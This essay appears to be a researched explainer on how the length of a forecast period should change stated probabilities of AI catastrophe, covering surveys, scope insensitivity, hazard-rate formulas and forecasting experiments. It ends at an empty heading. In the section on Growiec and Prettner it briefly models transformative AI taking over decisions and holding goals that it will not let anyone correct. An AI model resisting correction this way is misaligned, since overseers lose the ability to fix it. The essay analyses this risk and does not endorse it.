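# How the time horizon affects stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

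## The question, and what ignoring the horizon would look like

AI researchers, forecasters and members of the public regularly state a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Each probability applies to some period of time, whether or not the question names one. A 5% chance over the next five years calls for a very different response from a 5% chance over the next thousand, so it matters whether people considered the period when they gave their estimates.

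*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of survey questions well suited to testing whether the time horizon affects stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Some AI researchers were asked how likely they thought it that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got the same question with "within the next 100 years" added.

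The two wordings should get different answers, because the one without the five words covers the coming century and all the time after it. An AI takeover in 2090 would count under both wordings, but one in 2200 would count only under the wording with no time limit. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, writes in its *FAQ* that a 5% chance within 100 years is presumably at least 5% for all time.

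A person's probability of catastrophe with no time limit cannot logically be lower than their probability by the end of the century. They could consistently give the same number for both if they saw no risk after that. Few people can be that sure, so the number with no time limit should normally be somewhat higher. How much higher depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

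### Horizons and cumulative probabilities

The horizon of a probability question is the period it covers, such as "by 2050" or "within 100 years". Read literally, an undated question such as "Will AI ever wipe out humanity?" covers all future time, but some respondents may assume a shorter period, such as their children's lifetimes.

The answer to either kind of question is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at least once between now and the end of the horizon. A household that puts 10% on its boiler failing this winter must put at least 10% on it failing this winter or next, because the longer period contains the shorter one.

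A horizon can also be either a fixed date or a rolling window, and the two are easy to confuse. A fixed date gets closer as time passes, so "by 2100" covered 77 years for someone who answered in 2023 and covers 74 for someone who answers in 2026. A rolling window stays the same length while its end date moves. The journal version of the researcher survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, dates the answers to October 2023, so "within the next 100 years" then ran to October 2123. For a respondent in October 2026, it runs to October 2126. "By 2100" and "within 100 years" are therefore different questions, with end dates that were 23 years apart in 2023. A forecaster who has learned nothing new except that three more years passed without a catastrophe should give the same probability for "by 2100" as before, or a slightly lower one.

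The event has to stay the same too. Studies use "catastrophe" for anything from the death of a tenth of humanity to human extinction. If the question about the longer period also describes a milder event, a higher probability is little evidence of the horizon's effect.

### The experiment with the birds

Economists and psychologists call it scope insensitivity when people's answers barely change although the quantity in the question changes a lot. The best-known demonstration came out of a dispute over the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on the damage by contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for something that no market sells. The company funded a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a research organisation in North Carolina, to test the method.

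Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia in May and June 1991. The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, one of the main migration routes across the United States, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay for the nets each year through higher prices. The team randomly assigned three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds that died each year: about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

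Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, but it failed. About 400 people completed each version, and between 281 and 288 remained in each group after the team removed unusable answers.

| Birds saved each year | Mean payment, outliers removed | Mean payment, outliers left in | Median payment in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $162 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $127 | $25 |
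| 200,000 | $88 | $134 | $25 |

None of the team's tests found a significant difference between the three sets of answers. The shoppers may still have taken some account of the number, since individual answers varied widely enough to hide a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations, with the outliers removed, suggests that the true gap between the smallest and largest versions could have been as much as about $37. Even then, a hundredfold increase in birds would have raised the average payment by less than half.

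One reason for caution is that Exxon had an obvious interest in the result, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, maintains that the company influenced neither the choice of topics nor the conduct of the studies. The team also excluded 29% of the answers, many of them from people who named no amount or wrote zero in protest, but other exclusion rules led to the same conclusion. The questionnaire's wording may have mattered more. Along with the number of deaths, it gave the deaths as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, described as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". All three shares are small, so some of the flatness in the answers may come from shoppers who went by the shares.

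A second experiment in the same volume has attracted far less attention, but it is a closer model for questions about time. Desvousges and colleagues asked one group how much they would pay for local centres that would prevent most of the damage from oil spills of under 50,000 gallons. They asked another group about the same local centres plus regional ones that would also prevent most of the damage from larger spills. The larger package included the smaller one, just as all future time includes the next century. With outliers included, the median was $50 in both groups, and the mean was $190 for the smaller package and $144 for the larger one. The difference in means is in the wrong direction, but it could be due to chance.

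### From birds to years

If scope insensitivity affects probabilities for different numbers of years as it affects payments for different numbers of birds, people would give about the same probability of an AI catastrophe for a decade, a century and all time. On this account, respondents react to the idea of machines slipping out of control, and the length of the period hardly affects their answer.

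But the test is clearer for probabilities than for payments. There is no fixed amount more that a household ought to pay for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Incomes are limited, and a family may reasonably feel that $25 is its fair contribution to wildlife whatever the number. A catastrophe, however, must be at least as likely within a longer period as within a shorter one that is part of it. If the average probability falls as the horizon grows, something is clearly wrong with the estimates, at least where the groups are comparable and the fall is too large to be chance.

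Answers that barely change with the time horizon are harder to interpret. A researcher who thinks that all the danger lies in the first decades of very capable AI, and that humanity will be permanently safe from it afterward if it survives them, should give almost the same probability for 2100 as for all time. That researcher has not ignored the horizon. Similarly, someone who already puts 90% on a catastrophe within a century can add at most ten percentage points for the rest of the future. Equal answers are therefore evidence of neglect only to the extent that respondents saw some real risk in the extra years. Events whose risk is not expected to peak early provide a cleaner test, as in one experiment on whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months or within six.

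### One horizon each, or several at once

Researchers can look for the effect in two ways. In a separate-groups design, each respondent sees a single horizon, and researchers compare the groups' answers. The birds experiment used this design, as did the pair of extinction questions that opened this discussion, because no AI researcher saw more than one version. In a several-dates design, each respondent answers for two or more horizons and can see that they differ. Grace and colleagues used this design in the same survey as the extinction questions, to ask about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents to the HLMI questions gave three probabilities, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

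Asking separate groups about different periods tests whether the length of the period affects people's answers when nothing draws their attention to it. Most people who read or answer a question about AI risk are in that situation, since a poll or an interview usually offers only one period. However, this design can't show whether any one person is inconsistent. If the group asked about a century and the group asked about all time give the same average, nobody in either group has contradicted themselves, and any error appears only in the comparison. The method also needs large groups assigned at random, because differences between the people in each group can easily shift the averages by a few points.

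Boyle's more basic objection, in his foreword to the 2010 reprint of the birds study, is that people who see only one level of damage face a harder task than any they meet in a shop, where they can compare alternatives side by side. He cites later work in which respondents who saw several levels reacted more strongly to the differences. An expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration nonetheless insisted on independent samples for tests of this kind.

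Asking about several dates on one page removes that difficulty but creates another. Almost anyone filling in boxes for 10, 20 and 50 years will notice that the numbers ought to rise, and the layout encourages rising answers. Such answers therefore show that the respondent knows the rule, but not that they would have given the same 50-year figure if asked about 50 years alone on another day. The design can still show how a person spreads the risk over time, for instance whether most of it falls early or late, and it identifies anyone who gives a lower probability for a longer period.

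The two designs can therefore give different results without either being wrong. If separate groups give similar probabilities for different dates, but people who see the dates together give higher probabilities for later ones, the most likely explanation is that people understand that duration matters but do not think of it unprompted.

### Medians and means

Reports usually summarize a group's answers as one number, and the choice of number can determine whether the horizon seems to matter. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. A few answers far above the rest raise the mean but leave the median unchanged.

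In the birds data, the team classed ten answers from the group that read about 2,000 birds as outliers, and nine of those ten were between $2,000 and $5,000. Including the ten outliers raises the mean from $80 to $162. The median is $25 either way, because the middle of nearly 300 answers is the same whether the highest is $500 or $5,000.

Stated probabilities of catastrophe tend to be lopsided, with many near zero and a few very high. In an invented example, two groups of five people answer for different horizons. Asked about the next century, the first group answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Asked about all time, the second answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 90%. The median is 5% in both groups, so reporting only medians would suggest that the horizon made no difference. The mean rises from 13.6% to 25.6%, entirely because the two highest answers are higher in the second group.

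The mean, by contrast, is sensitive to extreme answers. In a separate-groups design, chance decides which group gets the few people with extreme views, and they can create a gap between the means or cancel a real one. People also like to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median often falls among many identical answers. Many answers have to change before it moves, and it then jumps to the next round number. An unchanged median is therefore weaker evidence that people ignored the horizon than it seems, and the mean and spread of the answers help in interpreting it.

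### Who collects the answers

Most of the figures on AI risk by horizon come from two organisations. One is AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists survey rounds with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The respondents know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no special skill at forecasting.

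The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys that ask experts about the future of AI. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares all three groups in a survey that opened in April 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts the institute's work among the major expert surveys, and warns that the framing of a question can substantially change the answers.

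## How a catastrophe probability should grow with its horizon

Judging whether respondents neglected the horizon requires knowing how much their probabilities should have grown with it. A horizon five times as long does not require five times the probability, and sometimes it requires almost no increase. The right increase depends on when a person thinks the danger will come, so no single curve is correct for everyone. But risk can build up over time in only a few basic ways, and most views about AI resemble one of them or a mixture.

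### The same risk every year

Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any given year, now and forever. Humanity then has a 99.9% chance of surviving the first year, and the same chance of surviving each later year that it reaches. The chance of surviving T years is 99.9% multiplied by itself T times, and the probability of catastrophe is the remainder:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

P(T) is the cumulative probability, T is the horizon in years and h is the yearly hazard rate.

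| Yearly hazard | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | more than 99.99% |

While the cumulative probability of catastrophe is small, it grows almost in proportion to the horizon. At a risk of 0.1% a year, extending the horizon from 20 years to 100 multiplies the probability by 4.8. The growth then slows, because a catastrophe can happen in a given year only if humanity has survived until then. Extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 multiplies the probability by less than seven.

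Any constant hazard, however small, adds up to 100% over all future time. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make this point in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which analyzes what might follow an AI takeover. ("P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI ends humanity.) They add that the average time until extinction is one divided by the hazard, or 1,000 years at 0.1% a year. So someone who puts 5% on AI extinction over all time can't also believe in a constant hazard from AI, unless they expect something else to end humanity first.

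### From a stated probability back to a yearly hazard

The same formula works in reverse. Given a stated probability P for a horizon of T years, the constant yearly hazard that would produce it is:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% chance within 100 years corresponds to about 0.05% a year, or one chance in 1,950. A 5% chance within five years corresponds to about 1% a year, which is twenty times as high. If that annual risk lasted for a century, the total risk would reach 64%. Two people who both say "5%" can therefore disagree widely about the danger if they have different periods in mind.

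Health economists use this conversion routinely, because clinical studies follow patients for different lengths of time. *Adding rituximab to chemotherapy for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma patients in Indonesia*, a cost analysis, uses a version with the natural logarithm, r = −ln(1 − p)/t, which gives nearly the same answer when the yearly risk is small. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of tooth decay in children, converts directly between periods by raising the chance of escaping the event to the power of the new period divided by the old one. This turns 5% in 20 years into 23% in 100 years, slightly less than the 25% that simple multiplication would give. The review lists hazards that vary over time as a limitation of the method, and this limitation is serious for AI.

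Answers for two dates show how a person's hazard varies. If P1 is the probability for the earlier date and P2 for the later one, the chance of a catastrophe between the dates, given that none has happened by the first, is:

(P2 − P1) / (1 − P1)

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 3% within 20 years and 4% within 100 implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the yearly risk will fall by more than 90% after the first 20 years. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, the 3% amounts to about 0.15% a year. The remaining percentage point covers the next 80 years. It is 1.03% of the 97% of cases in which no catastrophe happens in the first 20 years, or about 0.013% a year.

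### When nobody knows the hazard

Few people would claim to know the true hazard, and uncertainty about it changes how the cumulative probability should grow. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI carries a hazard of 0.5% a year and an 80% chance that it carries none. Their probability of catastrophe in the coming year is 0.1%, the same as in the constant case. But their cumulative probability is 1.9% over 20 years, 7.9% over 100 years and 19.9% over 1,000 years, and it can never exceed 20%.

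The cumulative probability of catastrophe levels off at longer horizons because each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence that AI is harmless. If AI is dangerous, humanity tends to die out early, so the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that AI is safe.

Research on impatience describes the same effect. An animal that stores food may lose it to a thief. If the hazard of theft is known and constant, the chance that the food is still there shrinks by the same fraction each day. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that when the hazard is uncertain, the animal should weight each possible hazard by its probability, which gives a survival curve that falls more slowly later on. The article credits Sozou with a special case in which the chance of survival after time t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the hazard at the start. With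 k at 0.1% a year, the probability of loss is 9.1% after 100 years and 50% after 1,000, compared with 9.5% and 63% for a constant hazard.

The same arithmetic applies to a group whose members disagree. If one respondent in five is sure the yearly hazard is 0.5% and the other four are sure it is zero, the group's mean answer is 1.9% for 20 years, 7.9% for 100 years and 19.9% for 1,000 years. The median is zero at every horizon, even though every member has fully accounted for the horizon's length.

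### When the risk depends on the arrival of advanced AI

A yearly hazard rate suits dangers like asteroids, which threaten humanity for as long as it stays on one planet. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this kind of danger a "state risk", meaning that it grows with the time spent exposed to it. A "step risk" comes from a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

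If the danger lies in the step, nothing can happen until the step does, and the horizon matters mainly because it limits how much time advanced AI has to arrive. The formula is then:

P(T) = A(T) × c

A(T) is the probability that advanced AI arrives by the end of the horizon, and c is the chance that its arrival soon ends in catastrophe. Suppose a respondent puts the probability of arrival at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 and 90% ever, and puts c at 10%. The table compares the respondent's probabilities of catastrophe with those from a constant hazard that starts in 2026 and gives the same probability by 2100.

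| Horizon | Advanced AI has arrived | Catastrophe, if arrival is the danger | Catastrophe, at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 1% | 0.45% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 5% | 2.7% |
| By 2100 | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Ever | 90% | 9% | 100% |

Extending the horizon from 2100 to all of the future correctly adds only one percentage point, because this respondent expects most arrivals to happen by 2100.

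Arrival by 2050, however, is five times as likely as arrival by 2030, so the risk of catastrophe should be five times as high too. Someone who said 5% for both dates would be claiming that half of the arrivals before 2030 end in catastrophe and none of those in the following two decades do. Some people may believe that a rushed arrival is much more dangerous than a later one, but few would put the later risk at zero.

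Growiec and Prettner break the risk down further. In their scheme, humanity is lost if transformative AI (systems that do every economically valuable task better than humans) arrives, takes over the important decisions, and has goals that conflict with human flourishing. It is also lost if the goals are good at first but go wrong later and the system won't let anyone correct them. With p1 for arrival, p2 for takeover, p3 for bad goals and p4 for goals that nobody can correct, the total is:

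p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Setting all four probabilities to 50%, which Growiec and Prettner label "radically agnostic", produces 19%. But they define p1 as the probability of arrival within a specified period, so the 19% applies to a period in which arrival has a 50% chance. With the other three left at 50%, a horizon with a 10% chance of arrival would lower the total to about 4%, and one with a 90% chance would raise it to about 34%.

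These figures assume that catastrophe comes soon after arrival. If it came 30 years after arrival instead, the figure for 2100 would depend on the probability of arrival by 2070, which is 62% if arrivals are spread evenly between 2050 and 2100. The probability of catastrophe by 2100 would then fall to 6.2%, while the all-time probability would stay at 9%. The increase after 2100 would be almost half of the 2100 figure instead of an eighth.

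Catastrophe may come after a long delay. Growiec and Prettner's path through p4 can take a long time, for instance if pollution from a fast-growing automated economy builds up unnoticed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller AI disruptions gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. On that view, there may be no single moment of arrival after which the danger has passed.

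A danger that persists after advanced AI arrives changes the all-time probability of catastrophe far more than a delay does. Suppose one arrival in ten soon leads to catastrophe, as before, and every later year with advanced AI carries a further 0.1% hazard. The probability by 2100 rises from 8% to about 11%, but the all-time probability rises from 9% to 90%, because a hazard that never stops eventually causes a catastrophe in every world where advanced AI arrives. Two people who nearly agree about this century can therefore give very different answers to a question with no end date.

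### Other ways for humanity to end

Something else may also end humanity before AI can. If a pandemic kills everyone in 2300, no AI will kill anyone in 2400. Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem of "competing risks", since a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for two constant hazards:

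P1(T) = h1/(h1 + h2) × (1 − e^(−(h1 + h2) × T))

Here P1(T) is the probability that AI ends humanity within T years, h1 is the hazard from AI, h2 is the hazard from everything else, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that either cause ends humanity within T years, and the fraction in front is AI's share of that probability.

If the two hazards are equal, AI's share is one half. As T grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so each cause's probability approaches 50%. Larger equal hazards only make this happen sooner, without changing the limit. If everything else is three times as dangerous as AI, AI's probability can't exceed 25%.

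| Horizon | AI at 0.1% a year, no other danger | AI at 0.1% a year, other causes also at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 43% |
| Ever | 100% | 50% |

Competition from other causes hardly changes the figure for AI over a century, but halves it over all time. Koller and colleagues imagine a trial in which a treatment halves the hazard of one disease and does not affect other causes of death. More of the treated patients eventually die of the other causes, because they live long enough to do so. For the same reason, someone who becomes more worried about engineered pandemics should lower their all-time figure for AI, even if their opinion of AI has not changed. Doubling the hazard from other causes in the table lowers the figure for AI from 50% to 33% over all time, but only from 9.1% to 8.6% over a century.

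Competing risks are easy to mishandle. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals, chosen because their patients were likely to face competing risks, and found at least one problem with how those risks were handled in 70% of them. The usual mistake was to estimate the risk of one disease as if patients could not die of anything else first, which overstates that risk. Survey respondents have less training and less time, so they probably make the same mistake when asked how likely it is that an AI catastrophe will ever happen.

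When the hazards change over time, the general formula is an integral, which *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients, applies to any number of causes:

P1(T) = ∫ S(u) × h1(u) du, from u = 0 to u = T

S(u) is the chance that humanity has survived all threats up to time u, and h1(u) is the hazard from AI at that time. Multiplying the two at each moment and adding up the results over the whole horizon gives the probability of an AI catastrophe within it.

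The ceiling is strictest for extinction, because it can happen only once. If "catastrophe" means the death of a tenth of humanity, AI could still cause one after an earlier disaster from another cause.

### A dangerous period that ends

If the hazard stays high in every century, humanity is unlikely to last long. At a constant 20% per century, it would survive about four more full centuries on average. Many people who think this century is very dangerous also hope that humanity will last for millions of years, which would require the danger to fall.

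The usual name for this idea, the "time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that many civilizations across the universe invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some set limits in time and get through to safety, and others perish. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), turns the idea into a model with N dangerous centuries, each with hazard r, followed by a much lower hazard for as long as humanity lasts. Writing s for the lower hazard, the cumulative probability after n centuries, once the dangerous period is over, is:

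P(n) = 1 − (1 − r)^N × (1 − s)^(n − N)

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in each of the first two centuries and 0.1% in each century after that, the cumulative probability is 20% after one century and 36% after two. It then grows much more slowly, reaching 36.5% after ten centuries and 42% after a hundred. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the cumulative probability would be 89% after ten centuries.

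Even a constant risk of 0.1% a century becomes near certainty over millions of years. If there are no competing risks, the all-time probability can stay well below 100% only if the hazard keeps shrinking, fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite. Growiec and Prettner write the chance of surviving to time t as e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the hazards up to t. If the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that, the sum is finite, and the probability of catastrophe over all time is about 19%.

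Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall like this. He argues that people who consider the present dangerous usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be even more powerful, so their reasoning suggests that the danger will rise. They need a further reason to expect safety.

One possible reason for risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall of the required size. He considers the example of the world's countries uniting, which would make them care about everyone's survival and not just their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting would raise the stakes for them at most twentyfold, and the argument requires an effect many times larger.

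Thorstad thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument, using an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so under certain conditions the hazard first rises and then falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that risk comes from consumption in this model, whereas the people who worry most about extinction worry about technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them toward it. And the model's result depends on societies dividing their resources in the best possible way, although each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety.

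Thorstad's criticism doesn't cover the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example because a single power uses it to manage every other threat. He sets this aside in a footnote. In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, an AI that could still revise its goals would invest in safety as the hazard grew, much as people do in Aschenbrenner's model, but one with fixed goals that ignored the growing danger would make extinction certain in the long run. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024), a reply to Thorstad, discusses settling space as another possible way out. Distance would protect a colony from an asteroid that hit the Earth, but it is less clear that it would protect one from a hostile AI, which could travel too.

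Someone who gives a 5% probability of catastrophe within 100 years and 6% ever is therefore taking a strong position. That leaves only about 1% for any time after that, so they consider the first century about five times as likely to bring a catastrophe as all later centuries combined.

### As the years pass without a catastrophe

Surveys repeat their questions, so a standard also has to cover how answers should change between rounds. If the hazard is constant at 0.1% a year, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 7.1% for someone answering in 2026, 4.9% in 2050 and 1.0% in 2090. The probability of one within the next 100 years is 9.5% in all three years.

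Uncertainty about the hazard should also make the rolling-window answer fall over time. The person who saw a 20% chance of a 0.5% yearly hazard started with a 7.9% probability of catastrophe in the next 100 years. After a century without a catastrophe, they should put only 13% on that hazard, which lowers their probability for the following 100 years to 5.2%. But after three years, the probability falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point, far too little for a survey to detect.

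If a forecaster's probability of catastrophe by a fixed date stays the same as the date approaches, the implied yearly risk rises. For example, a forecaster who gives 5% by 2100 in 2026 and again in 2036 has spread the same probability over 64 years instead of 74, which raises the implied yearly risk by about 16%. That increase is reasonable only if the decade brought worrying news about AI.

The chance of an event by a deadline and its chance in the next year can even move in opposite directions. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one will come by midnight and is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals.

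| Time, with no bus so far | Chance of a bus by midnight | Chance of a bus in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11:35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11:45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% |

The bus example can be divided into ten equally likely cases, six with a bus, each in a different interval, and four with no bus. Each interval that passes without a bus rules out one of the six. If no bus has come by 11:55, five cases are left, and a bus comes in only one of them.

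Falk and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 61 students in Massachusetts. Only 12 saw both that the chance by the deadline falls and that the chance in the next interval rises, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. In two-thirds of the answers, the student treated one of the two chances as constant. A forecaster who thinks that an AI catastrophe will come in the 2030s if it comes at all, with each year equally likely, faces the same problem as the tourist. After each year of that decade without a catastrophe, they should lower their probability of one by 2040 and raise their probability of one in the next year.

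If the danger depends on the arrival of advanced AI, the probability of catastrophe should change more with what has happened than with how much time has passed. The respondent described earlier put arrival at 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If advanced AI has not arrived by 2050, the probability of arrival by 2100 falls to 60%, so their catastrophe figure for 2100 falls from 8% to 6% and their all-time figure from 9% to 8%. If it arrived in 2049 and the outcome is still open, both figures should be close to 10%. If it arrived in 2035 and the dangerous phase passed safely, both should be close to zero.

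### Four checks on a set of answers

Imagine a respondent who gives these answers in 2026:

| Horizon | Advanced AI arrives | AI ends humanity |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 4% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 80% | 5% |
| Ever | 90% | 30% |

First, a catastrophe probability should never fall as its horizon grows, whatever one believes about AI. These answers meet that requirement, including the equal figures for 2050 and 2100, because the probability is allowed to stay the same.

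The next check is the hazard in each period. This respondent's figures imply a risk of about 1% a year until 2030, about 0.05% a year from then until 2050, none between 2050 and 2100, and then a 26% chance of extinction at some time after 2100. This pattern is consistent with the rules of probability, but it is hard to think of a reason for fifty perfectly safe years between two dangerous periods. More likely, the respondent considered each date separately.

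Comparing the respondent's extinction probabilities with their arrival dates for AI makes the problem clearer. They give a 10% probability that AI arrives by 2030, and expect 4 of those 10 percentage points to end in extinction. They put another 40 points on arrival between 2030 and 2050, but expect only one of those to end in extinction. After 2100, they put 25 points on extinction and only 10 on new arrivals. These answers can't all be right unless AI that arrived earlier stays dangerous, and in that case the safe half-century before 2100 is even harder to explain. This check works only with the respondent's own arrival dates, since other people's may be very different. The published estimates that Growiec and Prettner list range from 2027 to 2047.

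The last check is whether the all-time answer is too high. If AI could end humanity only once it is advanced, the answer can't exceed the chance that advanced AI ever arrives, which is 90% here. The answer and the chance that something else ends humanity first also can't add up to more than 100%. This respondent's 30% is within both limits, unless they also believe that something else has a 75% chance of ending humanity first. The two probabilities would then add up to 105%, and the respondent would have to lower at least one of them.

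## Why people neglect the length of a period

The best-known evidence that people neglect the length of a period comes from an experiment on the Syrian civil war by the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The team is better known for winning a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants put probabilities on hundreds of world events and were scored for accuracy. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the winning strategy, which was to pick the top performers each year and put them in elite teams of superforecasters.

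Tetlock and Dan Gardner report the experiment in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had studied scope insensitivity in his own contingent-valuation experiments, predicted that most forecasters would ignore the time frame of a question. The team asked one randomly selected group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and a separate group how likely it was to fall within six. It did this with ordinary forecasters and again with superforecasters.

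| Group | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 6 months, at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance of collapse within three months and a 41% chance within six. Together, these figures imply a chance of less than 2% in the second three months. At a constant hazard, the extra three months should have added 24 percentage points instead of one. Superforecasters added nine points, when a constant hazard called for about 13.

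Comparing averages in this way is slightly too strict, because a group whose members disagree should show a smaller rise than a group whose members all say 40%. If m is the mean three-month answer and v is the variance of the answers, a constant hazard for each person gives a six-month mean of:

1 − (1 − m)² − v

Suppose the answers that averaged 40% had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Then v is 0.0625, and the six-month mean should have been 58%. It would have stayed at 40% only if everyone in the first group had answered either 0% or 100%.

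A forecaster could also have believed that the fighting around the capital would decide the regime's fate within weeks, and that the regime would be safe if it survived. But superforecasters followed the same war and saw plenty of risk in the later months. The regime outlasted both periods and fell only in December 2024. That outcome favours the lower probabilities, but it doesn't show how much higher the six-month probability should have been than the three-month one.

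The evidence is thin, however. The book's account gives no group sizes and no measure of how much the answers varied. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), a series of seminars, describes the comparison as six months against twelve. The Assad question, with its near-identical answers of 40% and 41%, is also an extreme case. Mellers ran several studies of this kind, and in the others ordinary forecasters did give higher probabilities for longer periods, though the increases were too small. Partial adjustment seems to be the usual result.

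### Answering an easier question

Kahneman attributes this neglect to attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. As an example, Tetlock compares Tom Friedman, a famous *New York Times* columnist, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. People who know neither man's record are tempted to decide which of them forecasts better by asking which is more eminent. Flack is a superforecaster, but nobody has measured Friedman's accuracy.

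In the Assad case, the forecaster would think of reasons the regime might survive, such as its well-armed supporters and powerful regional allies, and reasons it might fall, such as mass defections from the army and rebels who have brought the fighting to the capital. The two sides would feel about equally strong, and the forecaster would turn that feeling into a number near 50%. None of these reasons indicates when the regime would fall, so the forecaster would have given the same number if the question had covered six months or two years. They would have judged how strong the case for a collapse is and reported the result as the chance of a collapse within three months.

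The tournament produced a clear example that did not involve time. One question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to Tetlock, some participants with strong views read this as a question about whether Israel had killed Arafat, rather than about a laboratory result, and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways.

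Tetlock also connects the neglect of time with the appeal of a good story. He describes two versions of a question about the next 30 years. One is about a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and the other is about such a flood caused by a dam collapsing in an earthquake. The second can't be more likely, because it is one way the first can happen. But it is easier to picture, and people who judge by the story may give it a higher probability. If AI risk estimates work the same way, a vivid account of how machines take over could change them more than adding fifty years to the period would.

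*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people asked for a probability often judge a "causal propensity" instead. They form a view of what a government is able and willing to do, and once they have labelled it aggressive, they keep that label. Such a judgment has no natural place on a scale from 0% to 100%, and it doesn't change with the length of the period. People have to convert it into a number, and the number they choose for the first period becomes an anchor for later ones. Someone who has concluded that AI is "dangerous" would face the same difficulty in turning that word into figures for 2030 and 2100.

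If people neglect the length of a period only because it doesn't come to mind, asking the same person about several dates together should largely correct the neglect. People who anchor on their first answer would still give later answers that are too close to it.

### Bad arithmetic and assumed periods

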